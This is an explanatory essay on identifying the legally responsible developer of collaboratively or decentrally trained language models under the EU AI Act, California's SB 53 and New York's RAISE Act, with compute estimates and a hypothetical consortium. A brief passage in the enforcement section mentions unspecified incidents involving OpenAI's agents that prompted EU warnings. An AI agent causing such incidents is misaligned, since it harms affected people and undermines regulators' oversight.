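# Who counts as the legal developer of a collaboratively or decentrally trained model

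## How several parties come to train one model

Laws on advanced AI models place most of their duties on a single party, the model's developer. This party is the "provider" under the EU AI Act and the "frontier developer" under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It is usually easy to identify, because one company employs the engineers, pays for the computers and publishes the model under its own name.

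Some models have many makers. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a language model that hundreds of researchers created together on a supercomputer funded by the French government. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 separate suppliers of computers, most of whom appear in the acknowledgements only under an online handle. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training anyone with suitable machines could join without asking permission, and reports at least 70 participants. If the law covers such a model, somebody has to document it and answer a regulator's questions. Working out who that is requires knowing what the various makers do and whether the model is large enough for the law to apply.

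### Training on one site and on many

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training begins with a large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips analyze a batch of data, change the weights slightly so that the model fits that batch better, send the change to all the other chips, and take the next batch. A shorter fine-tuning phase then turns the result into a usable assistant. At release, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model from there, or uploads them to a public site, where anyone can download the full set and run, copy or alter the model without further help from its makers.

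Passing the changes around is the step that causes trouble over long distances. Inside a data center, short and very fast cables carry them. Over a home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years if every update were shared, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

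The usual remedy is to share less often and to send less each time. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers published in 2023, every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps before it contacts the others. One round goes like this. All sites start from the same weights, θ. Site r trains on its own portion of the data and arrives at slightly different weights, θ_r. It works out the difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r, compresses it and sends it off. Every site then averages the differences from all R sites and applies the result:

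new θ = θ − α × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_R) / R

Here α sets how far the shared model moves. With α = 1 and no compression, the new model is the average of all the copies. INTELLECT-1 was trained with a version of this method. Its sites trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, then sent their differences in a coarse 8-bit form. Together, these measures cut traffic by a factor of 400. Covenant-72B's sites trained alone for 20 minutes at a time. They sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, and carried what they had left out into later rounds. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average. Averaging also affects responsibility, because nobody can tell which contributor made a given part of the finished weights.

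Covenant-72B's training run was permissionless, meaning that anyone who followed the protocol could join without approval or proof of identity, but somebody still wrote the rules that decided whose work counted. A run that admits strangers needs some defense against useless or hostile updates, so a validator program tested a sample of the submissions by measuring the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying each one. It also marked down contributors whose updates improved the model more on other data than on the data they were supposed to use, a likely sign of copying. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and 16.9 had their work merged, with a cap of 20.

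Copying the whole model to every site is expensive. Each Covenant participant had to run eight B200 chips. Macrocosmos, which has a competing system, says in its post *Orion-100B* that these cost about $50 an hour, and objects that almost no one can join on those terms. The alternative is to split the model across machines. To train Pluralis-8B, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) split its 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages, so that each of the 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware, held one stage and never the full weights. Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, still hosted the services that monitored it and saved the model's progress, and a single gatekeeper program admitted each new machine.

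Contributors can also help without computing any updates. In some later-stage training, their machines run the current model to produce worked answers, and a smaller group of machines scores those answers and adjusts the weights. Epoch AI notes that in INTELLECT-2, the largest run of this kind through 2025, the machines producing answers used four times as much computing power as those doing the training.

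### One owner or many

Large companies also train across several sites, and writers on policy often use the same word for both practices. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling training "distributed" when one central coordinator runs distant pools of computers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralized" when a community provides the computers and there is no central coordinator. These terms are not settled, and *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, calls both kinds decentralized. It separates an "organizational" form, with Meta's Llama 3 as its example, from a "community-driven" form, with INTELLECT-1 as its example.

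Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training by the absence of a coordinator, but in their diagram they sort models by the number of parties and places involved. They class INTELLECT-1 as decentralized, although the company Prime Intellect organized its training, and the team decided to go back to a saved copy when four of 12 machines dropped out at once. They also write that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet, so on a strict reading of their definition no model would qualify. A more workable definition is that training is decentralized when the computers belong to different parties and are linked over the internet. Whether anyone directs the run is then a separate question, which has to be answered case by case and matters more for the law.

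Distributed training rarely makes the developer hard to identify, because a company that trains a model in several places is still one company. Transformer cites research that only around a dozen companies own data centers able to supply a frontier model's computing power, even across several locations.

Many parties can also build a model together but train it in one place, as with BLOOM and Apertus, a Swiss model family. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists authors from ten institutions, and the training ran on one supercomputer. Neither model is decentralized in the technical sense, but for both it is unclear which of the participants is the developer.

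### Who does what

Seven roles recur across these projects.

- The coordinator sets up the run and directs it.
- Code authors write the training software and the methods inside it. Prime Intellect wrote its own framework, but built it around DiLoCo and based the model's design on Llama 3.
- Data suppliers collect and clean the text. For most of INTELLECT-1's training, 55% of the mix was FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset from the company Hugging Face.
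- Compute contributors supply computers to a run that someone else set up. INTELLECT-1's contributors donated theirs, while Covenant-72B's earned rewards.
- Funders pay for machines or staff. They may be states, as with BLOOM, or investors, who by the estimate of Kryś and colleagues had put about $145 million into decentralized-training startups by mid-2025.
- The uploader puts the finished weights on a public site.
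- The repository host runs that site.

One participant can fill several of these roles. In INTELLECT-1, Hugging Face supplied data, contributed computing power, employed one of the report's authors and hosted the finished weights. Arcee AI contributed machines and provided the tools for fine-tuning. Readers therefore learn little from a list of participants until they know which roles each one filled.

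### Which models are large enough to matter

The laws measure a model's scale by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language, or images or video from text, should count as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties such as model evaluation and incident reporting. The California and New York laws apply from 10^26 FLOP.

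For the common type of language model, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to correct the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on any given token, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that follows the Commission's method, counts only those. Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% for either method.

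When a developer makes a model by merging or averaging weights, the guidelines count the computation used to produce all of those weights toward the cumulative total that determines whether the model poses systemic risk. If 20 contributors split a training run this way, their combined computation can exceed the threshold even if each contributor stays far below it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
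|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | under | under | under |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | under | under | under |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | about 370 billion (implied) | 3.9 × 10^23 | over | under | under |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | over | under | under |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | over | under | under |
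| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | about 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | over | under | under |

The token count in BLOOM's row is derived from the usual estimate of the model's total training compute. The exact count hardly matters, since a model with 176 billion parameters passes the first threshold with anything above 95 billion tokens. For Apertus-70B, Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculate 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% more than the formula gives. The last row adds the further 2 trillion tokens on which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, continued to train the same model. Even with the full 30% error added, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

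Collaborative models have crossed the lowest threshold, 10^23, and one of them, Covenant-72B, was trained over the internet. None in the table has reached 10^25, although Apertus would with roughly 7 trillion more tokens, and none is near 10^26. The two smallest fall below 10^23, partly because the Commission raised its threshold after a public consultation. The examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The threshold is only an indication, and a smaller model still counts if it proves unusually general.

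Claims about the "largest" decentralized run often refer only to parameter count. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest, a 100-billion-parameter model that Macrocosmos trained on 48 A100 chips. At the speed and utilization that the Commission assumes for the A100, 48 of them would need about two years to match the total compute used to train Covenant-72B.

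### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-trained models had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, against five times a year for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up after five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold and does not expect decentralized training to catch up this decade. It considers the technical obstacles manageable but expects a shortage of computers for such runs, since companies that can afford data centers have little reason to train over the internet.

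Covenant-72B, which finished after that estimate, fits the cautious view. It used eight times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1, whose training ended 16 months before the Covenant report appeared. That is growth of nearly five times a year, close to the frontier's pace, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend. At the published settings, a Covenant round with all 20 places filled performs about 10^20 FLOP and takes about 21 minutes. A network of that size would need roughly four years of unbroken rounds to reach 10^25 FLOP, and roughly forty to reach 10^26.

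The gap in capability may be wider than the gap in FLOP, because training separate copies of a model wastes some of the computation. According to figures cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, compares Covenant-72B to a model that users would have been happy with in 2023 or 2024.

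Much larger networks are conceivable. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as one guide to their possible size. At its peak, that network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but well below the American one. Kryś and colleagues warn that such figures do not carry over directly, because training a model is a very different workload from simulating proteins. Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose participants own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirty times the threshold in California and New York.

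## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act

Large collaborative models such as BLOOM, Covenant-72B and Apertus probably count as general-purpose AI models, so the AI Act places duties on their providers. The provider can be hard to identify because the definition in Article 3(3) combines several conditions, and different members of a group can meet different ones.

Under the EU AI Act's definition, which the European Commission quotes in its July 2025 guidelines, a provider can be an individual, a company or other legal person, a public authority, an agency or some "other body". To qualify, it must develop the model, or have someone else develop it, and place it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not users pay for it.

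### The four elements

Any university, company or individual counts as a person or body. It is less clear whether a group with no legal existence of its own counts, such as an unincorporated research collaboration. The words "other body" appear to allow for such a group, since the definition already lists individuals and legal persons and the phrase would otherwise add little. The Commission does not explain the phrase, though it accepts that a "collaborative" can be a provider.

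A provider must also develop the model or have it developed, so someone who commissions a model without writing any code can be a provider. Neither Article 3(3) nor the guidelines set a minimum contribution for developing, so it is unclear whether someone who lends a computer for a weekend has "developed" the model. The answer seldom affects who counts as the provider, because that person does not release the model.

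Placing on the market means the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This can happen through a public repository, a cloud service, a chatbot, a mobile app or an API (a connection through which other software can use the model). Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Later copying published weights to a second site does not make someone the provider, because only the first supply matters. Whether volunteers who give a model away are engaged in commercial activity is a separate question, which arises with BLOOM.

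In many decentralized runs, contributors exchange full copies of the weights for weeks before any release. These exchanges probably do not place the model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a model still in training seems to fit that exclusion.

The name is the easiest element to check, because a regulator can read it on the model's page. But it can mislead if a joint project uses a name that belongs to none of its members, or a brand that one member registered before the others joined.

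The Commission applies the market and name conditions both to those who develop a model and to those who have one developed. In one of its examples, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, A places it on the market, and the Commission names A as the provider. A literal reader could instead apply the conditions only to those who *have* a model developed, which would make every developer a provider even if somebody else released the model.

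### An invented project

Suppose a university in Lisbon starts a project to build a language model called Kestrel. It hires a software company in Lyon, which writes the code and runs the training. Two hundred volunteers connect their own machines. A foundation in The Hague owns the Kestrel trademark but has no part in the training. When the model is ready, the foundation uploads it to a public repository that another company runs.

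| Party | Person or body | Develops it or has it developed | Places it on the market | Own name or trademark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | yes | yes, has it developed | no | no |
| Software company | yes | yes, develops it | no | no |
| Volunteers | yes | arguable | no | no |
| Foundation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Repository host | yes | no | no | no |
| The project as a whole | if it is an "other body" | yes | yes, through the foundation | yes, if the foundation holds the name for it |

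No single participant meets all four conditions. A regulator could still find a provider in one of three ways. It could argue that the foundation had the model developed, if documents showed that the foundation had asked for it. It could treat the foundation as the university's agent, which would mean that the university placed the model on the market, although the trademark would still not be the university's. Or it could treat the whole project as one body, which would meet every condition but might have no bank account, staff or address.

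If the university owned the trademark and uploaded the model itself, it would be the provider, no matter how many volunteers had helped. A project can therefore settle much of the question in advance by deciding who will publish the model and under whose name.

The volunteers may have supplied all the computing power, but the definition does not cover them individually because they neither released the model nor put their names on it. The same is true of most code authors and data suppliers.

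### The Commission's examples

The guidelines give four examples of who the provider is, and in three of them one party is in charge. An actor is the provider if it develops a model and places it on the market, or if it has someone else develop the model and then places it on the market. An actor that develops a model and uploads it to a repository is also the provider, even when another company hosts the repository. On that view, Kestrel's repository host has no provider duties.

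The fourth example covers a "collaborative or consortium" that has different individuals or organizations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. In that case, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The group itself might be the provider instead, and the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment.

The coordinator is usually the provider for both collaboratives and consortia. Read alone, the quoted sentence could mean that a consortium is itself the provider, but the next sentence rules this out because it lists "the collaborative or the consortium" as the alternative to the coordinator.

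The example survived public consultation almost untouched. An April 2025 draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, differs only in having "and/or" where the final text has "or". (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.) The changes around the example matter more:

- The draft left the words "under its own name or trademark" out of its quotation of Article 3(3), and the final version restores them. This makes it harder to ignore whose name is on a model.
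- The AI Office introduced its list as one that "clarifies which entity is the provider". The Commission offers only "insights" and adds that readers should interpret the examples in line with Article 3(3), again case by case.
- The draft set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP, which Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 would both have crossed.

### What the consortium example leaves open

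The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the European Commission, which acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's interpretation still matters because it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A group that the Commission treats as having a coordinator would have to go to court to overturn that decision. The guidelines also apply only to the AI Act, and other laws determine who must pay if the model harms somebody.

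A more practical weakness is that the Commission never defines "coordinator". In the Kestrel project, each partner coordinated part of the work: the university started the project and chose the partners, the software company directed the training from day to day, and the foundation controlled the release. European research consortia often have a partner with the title of coordinator, but the job may consist of managing a grant and collecting reports. That partner could be responsible for documenting a model that its staff never trained.

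According to a footnote in the guidelines, who controls the weights may be an important factor when it is unclear whether the original provider or a later party modified a model. The Commission does not extend this factor to consortia, but the same reasoning applies, since whoever controls the weights can decide whether to release them. As a test of who the provider is, it would work well for a run like Pluralis-8B, where no contributor's machine held the whole model and the company saved the training progress centrally, but poorly where every site holds a full copy, as in DiLoCo.

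The example also covers only groups that place the model on the market as a group. A Kestrel volunteer with a full copy of the weights might instead publish them early, against the project's wishes. The release would then be the volunteer's, not the project's, and it might be non-commercial, under a false name, or both. None of the Commission's four examples fits this case, and on a strict reading of Article 3(3) the model may have no provider.

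Even the phrase "developed for it" fits awkwardly, because it suggests a group that orders a model from outside builders, whereas in most collaborations the members build the model themselves. The Commission probably means to cover both cases, since it refers to a "collaborative", but it does not explain how a group can be separate from its members.

None of the examples in the guidelines makes two parties providers of the same model and divides the work between them. A consortium can still share tasks by contract, with one partner writing the documentation and another handling copyright. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the choice between coordinator and consortium depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements", but the guidelines do not mention contracts at this point. A contract that names the provider would be useful evidence,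 but it is unlikely to protect a partner that in fact ran the project and released the model under its own name.

On these points, the European Commission's *General FAQ* only repeats the definition and refers readers to the guidelines for examples of collaborative development.

### Models first supplied outside the EU

Many collaborative projects have no base in Europe, but the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are. It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a project whose model reaches Europe inside someone else's product.

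Suppose an American group supplies its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a chatbot that it sells in Germany. The European Commission treats the model as being on the EU market once the chatbot goes on sale in the EU. The American group is then the model's provider, even though it never dealt with a European customer. The Canadian company may be the chatbot's provider, which carries separate duties.

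The result changes if the group has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use of the model there, including use inside other products. If the Canadian company still offers its chatbot in the EU, it becomes the provider of the model as well as of the chatbot. The April draft had no such exception, so the original developer always stayed responsible.

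It is unclear how a developer can exclude the EU market from a model's release. In *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission doesn't explain further what form an exclusion should take, and sees a possible opening for developers that want to avoid the Act's duties. If an open model's license forbids use in the EU but people there can still download the model, the developer has arguably supplied it there anyway. Blocking visitors from the EU would make the exclusion more convincing. Exclusion is harder for a leaderless group, because somebody must have the authority to exclude a market on behalf of everyone else.

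A license that shuts out Europe would probably also fail the Commission's standard for open-source status. The Commission understands open access as the right of anyone interested to obtain the model freely, and it says user checks must not unfairly discriminate on grounds such as country of origin. The group would lose little without the open-source exemption, since it would have no EU duties to be exempt from. But a company that brought the model into Europe anyway could inherit the full set of duties, including documenting a training run it had never seen.

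### What the provider has to do

The provider of a general-purpose model of any size has four duties. It must write technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model the information they need to do so. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there.

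These duties continue after release. The provider has to keep the documentation current throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model. Someone else who alters a model can become the provider of the altered version, under a test based on the computing power used. A volunteer project may have dissolved by the time a regulator writes to it, whereas a company can assign staff to this work for years.

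Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks continuously, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The AI Office counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident. In a run on hundreds of privately owned machines, the infrastructure belongs to people whom the coordinator may never have met. If each of them holds the full weights, protecting the weights against theft achieves little.

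The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of it becoming clear that it will. This can mean giving notice before training begins, because developers plan large runs and reserve computers in advance, so they can estimate the total. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main run, followed by close monitoring if that estimate is below the threshold. A notice must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method.

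That reasoning assumes the developer knows how many computers will be available. In a permissionless run, the number depends on who chooses to join. A run planned for 6 × 10^24 FLOP might attract twice as many machines as expected and pass the threshold before it ended. Somebody would have to track the total, and the two weeks would start when the excess became foreseeable.

Nobody fully meets the definition of a provider until the model is on the market, but the notice may be due months earlier. The Commission therefore uses "providers" to include those who are still training, or only planning to train, a model "with a view to placing it on the market". This makes no difference for a single company, but a collaboration that has not yet decided who will publish its model may not know who must send the notice.

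The Commission can place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, which carries heavier duties, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and the heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

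### What an open-source release removes

Most collaborative models are free to download, and the Act lightens the load for many of them. The table shows which duties remain.

| Duty | Ordinary release | Qualifying open-source release | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | applies | removed | applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | applies | removed | applies |
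| Copyright policy | applies | applies | applies |
| Public summary of training content | applies | applies | applies |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | applies | removed | applies |
| Notice to the Commission | none | none | applies |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | none | none | applies |

The logic is that an open release lets anyone examine the model's weights and design, so separate documentation matters less. The weights do not reveal what texts the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so those two duties stay.

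To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its license bans commercial use or requires large companies to buy a separate license. The European Commission allows narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular users.

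The developer must not make money from access either. This rules out charging for downloads, and the Commission also counts offering the model only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertising. Optional paid support is acceptable. These examples concern money from users or advertisers, and they don't settle how to treat a project like Covenant-72B, which pays its contributors in tokens.

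When a model has many makers, the exemption for open models removes the paperwork but leaves the duties that depend most on knowing what everyone did. If the makers brought their own data, only someone with records from all of them can accurately summarize the training content. The exemption also removes the requirement to appoint an EU representative. The provider is hardest to find when a scattered group abroad makes an open model, and the AI Office may then have no contact in Europe.

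### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. According to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain an old model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap in compliance.

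Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, including a research group with no income. The Commission can take the circumstances into account and set a lower fine.

A withdrawal order may achieve little against an open model, because the provider can delete its upload but not the copies others have downloaded. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, when intervention would do more good. To use that power on a collaborative model, the Commission would have to identify the responsible party during training.

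The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The office expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance, or to have met its requirements in another way. Providers that do not sign have to explain their own measures and may face more questions.

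*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The warning followed incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first test of the rules. The Commission knows whom to contact at companies like these, but with a consortium it might first have to determine who the provider is, and it has limited capacity to investigate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

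The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended many parts of the Act from 27 July 2026 but did not change or clarify the definition of a provider in Article 3(3). It also left the duties of model providers and the fines they face unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph on codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), likewise lists no change to who counts as a provider. The omnibus capped some penalties for mid-sized companies at the lower of two amounts, but the cap does not apply to fines on model providers.

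Under an amendment to the Act, the AI Office now supervises most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, or belongs to the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group) as the model's provider. The provider's identity can therefore determine who supervises a product. Suppose a consortium publishes a model and one of its members builds a chatbot on it. If that member is the coordinator and therefore the model's provider, the AI Office supervises the chatbot. If the consortium as a whole is the provider, the member may count as a separate company, in which case a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot.

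The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as it gains experience and as the courts interpret the Act. In April 2026 its web page still presented them as its current, non-binding interpretation, and in August the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu still included the consortium example. The AI Office encourages developers to contact it informally during training, so a consortium that is unsure of its position could ask which member the Commission would regard as the coordinator, without waiting for a revision.

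## Who is the frontier developer in California and New York

In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is whoever trained the model with enough computing power, regardless of who released it or under whose name. Those two facts largely determine who the provider is in the EU, so one project can have different responsible parties there and in the two states. In the Kestrel example, the foundation was a candidate for provider because it released the model, but it could not be a frontier developer, however large Kestrel became, because it neither did nor directed any training.

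California's definition comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. New York's comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect and copied California's wording almost exactly. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train it. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with that much computing power, and a foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

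No collaborative model is near that threshold yet, so most of the questions below concern future projects. But a group can reach the threshold much sooner by building on a model that a company has already trained.

### What counts as training

Many participants could meet the training condition. A contributor whose machines compute updates has helped train the model in the ordinary sense, and neither legislature set a minimum share. A coordinator that launches a run has initiated the training, even if others do the computing.

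The scope of "initiated" is less clear. It could mean starting a run that others carry out, in which case a university that commissioned a model might qualify without writing any code. Or it could mean only that training has begun but not finished. The grammar slightly favors the second, narrower meaning, because "has trained" is paired with "has used" the computing power, and "initiated" with "intends to use" it. On that reading, the phrase is meant to stop a company from claiming that it is not a developer until the run is finished.

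A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through its run does not yet fit the definition. Its maker may already be a frontier developer, but most duties concern frontier models and have little effect until the model's training compute passes the threshold. California's whistleblower protections can start earlier because that chapter of SB 53 refers to risks from foundation models, which have no minimum size.

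### A run with 300 contributors

The computing condition excludes far more people. Whom it excludes depends on what it means for a person to "use" computing power, and neither law defines "use."

Suppose a training run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A small non-profit coordinates it, writes the software, chooses the data and supplies 5 × 10^24 operations from its own machines. Three hundred contributors supply the rest over the internet. The largest, a company with a data center, supplies 10^25 operations, and the other 299 average about 3.5 × 10^23 each. The model is a frontier model because the total exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. The table shows who its developer is under three readings of the definition.

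| Party | Operations supplied | Only a person's own computers count | Computers used at a person's direction count | The group is one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 5 × 10^24 | not a developer | developer | member of the developer |
| Largest contributor | 10^25 | not a developer | not a developer | member of the developer |
| Each other contributor | 3.5 × 10^23 on average | not a developer | not a developer | member of the developer |
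| All 301 together | 1.2 × 10^26 | not considered | not considered | developer |

If only a person's own computers count, the model has no developer. The coordinator falls short of the computing threshold by a factor of 20 and the largest contributor by a factor of ten. Part of the text supports this reading. To decide whether a developer is "large", both laws add its revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning any person that controls it, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. The computing condition has no such wording, although both legislatures knew how to combine the figures of several parties.

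But ownership of the computers can't be the test, because AI companies often rent them. A company that trained a model entirely in a rented cloud would then not be a frontier developer, and neither legislature can have meant that. Another possible reading is that a person uses the computers it owns or pays for. Under that reading, a coordinator that paid its contributors would be a developer, while one that relied on donated computing would not, even if the two models were identical.

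A person is better understood as using any computers that work at its direction. A company that rents cloud servers uses them, although someone else owns them. The coordinator is in a similar position, because the contributors' machines run its software on data that it chose. It has therefore used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is the frontier developer. The contributors are not frontier developers, because each directs only its own machines. The California Legislature also instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to serve the law's purposes, and a reading that left a frontier model without a developer would undermine those purposes.

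The comparison with a cloud is limited because a cloud customer usually has a contract for the machines, whereas volunteers can disconnect whenever they like. A coordinator that assigns every batch of data directs the run more than one that publishes a protocol and then merges whatever arrives. The laws offer no test for how much direction is enough, so a court would have to decide.

Intention is also harder to determine when anyone can join. A coordinator that plans for 8 × 10^25 operations but ends at 1.2 × 10^26 would become a frontier developer partway through the run. A coordinator that aims for 1.2 × 10^26 but stalls at a third of that probably becomes a frontier developer at the start, but most of the duties never apply because it never has a frontier model.

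If the group counts as a single person, it does not matter who directed whom, because the group used all the computing power. Neither law limits a model to one developer, so New York could treat both the coordinator and the group as frontier developers of the same model.

### Whether a group is a person

New York's definition of "person" includes individuals, firms, partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". A research consortium might already be a joint venture or an association. The phrase "group of persons acting in concert" could also cover contributors who have no organization.

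The RAISE Act does not define "acting in concert". The ordinary meaning covers people who knowingly pool their updates in one set of weights under shared rules, but not a firm that rented a server to one of them and never heard of the run. Contributors who joined for a weekend, or only for the payment, are less clear cases.

Whether these doubtful members count can decide whether the group is a developer, because its members must together have used enough computing power. If a court left out the largest contributor and 30 average ones, the remaining participants would have used just under 10^26 operations. The model would still be a frontier model, but the smaller group would not be its developer.

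The word "nongovernmental" suggests that a state agency or national laboratory is not a "person" under the RAISE Act, so a model built only by such bodies might have no frontier developer. It is unclear whether a group of public and private bodies working together counts as nongovernmental. Public bodies often supply the computers for collaborative models, as France did for BLOOM.

California's SB 53 uses "person" without defining it, and the codified definitions section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has no entry for it. "Person" has to include companies, because the act defines an affiliate as one person that controls another. Where legislators meant only human beings, they wrote "natural person", as in the rule that a developer must give natural persons a way to contact it.

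These clues do not settle whether 300 strangers with no organization are a person. A court would also have to consider general definitions elsewhere in California law, ordinary usage and the statute's purpose. American courts have allowed some suits against online groups that claimed to have no one in charge, which would help the state's argument. Even so, a group is easier to treat as the developer in New York, where the definition mentions groups, than in California.

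### Building on an existing model

A group can end up with a frontier model without supplying 10^26 operations itself. Both laws count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If volunteers download an open model that a company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22, the altered version is also a frontier model.

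The volunteers are probably not frontier developers, because they used only 10^22 operations themselves. A regulator could object that the computing condition refers back to the threshold for frontier models, and that the original run counts toward that threshold. But on that reading, a student who made a material change to an open frontier model at home would have the same basic duties as the company that built it. Counting only the operations the student used is more natural.

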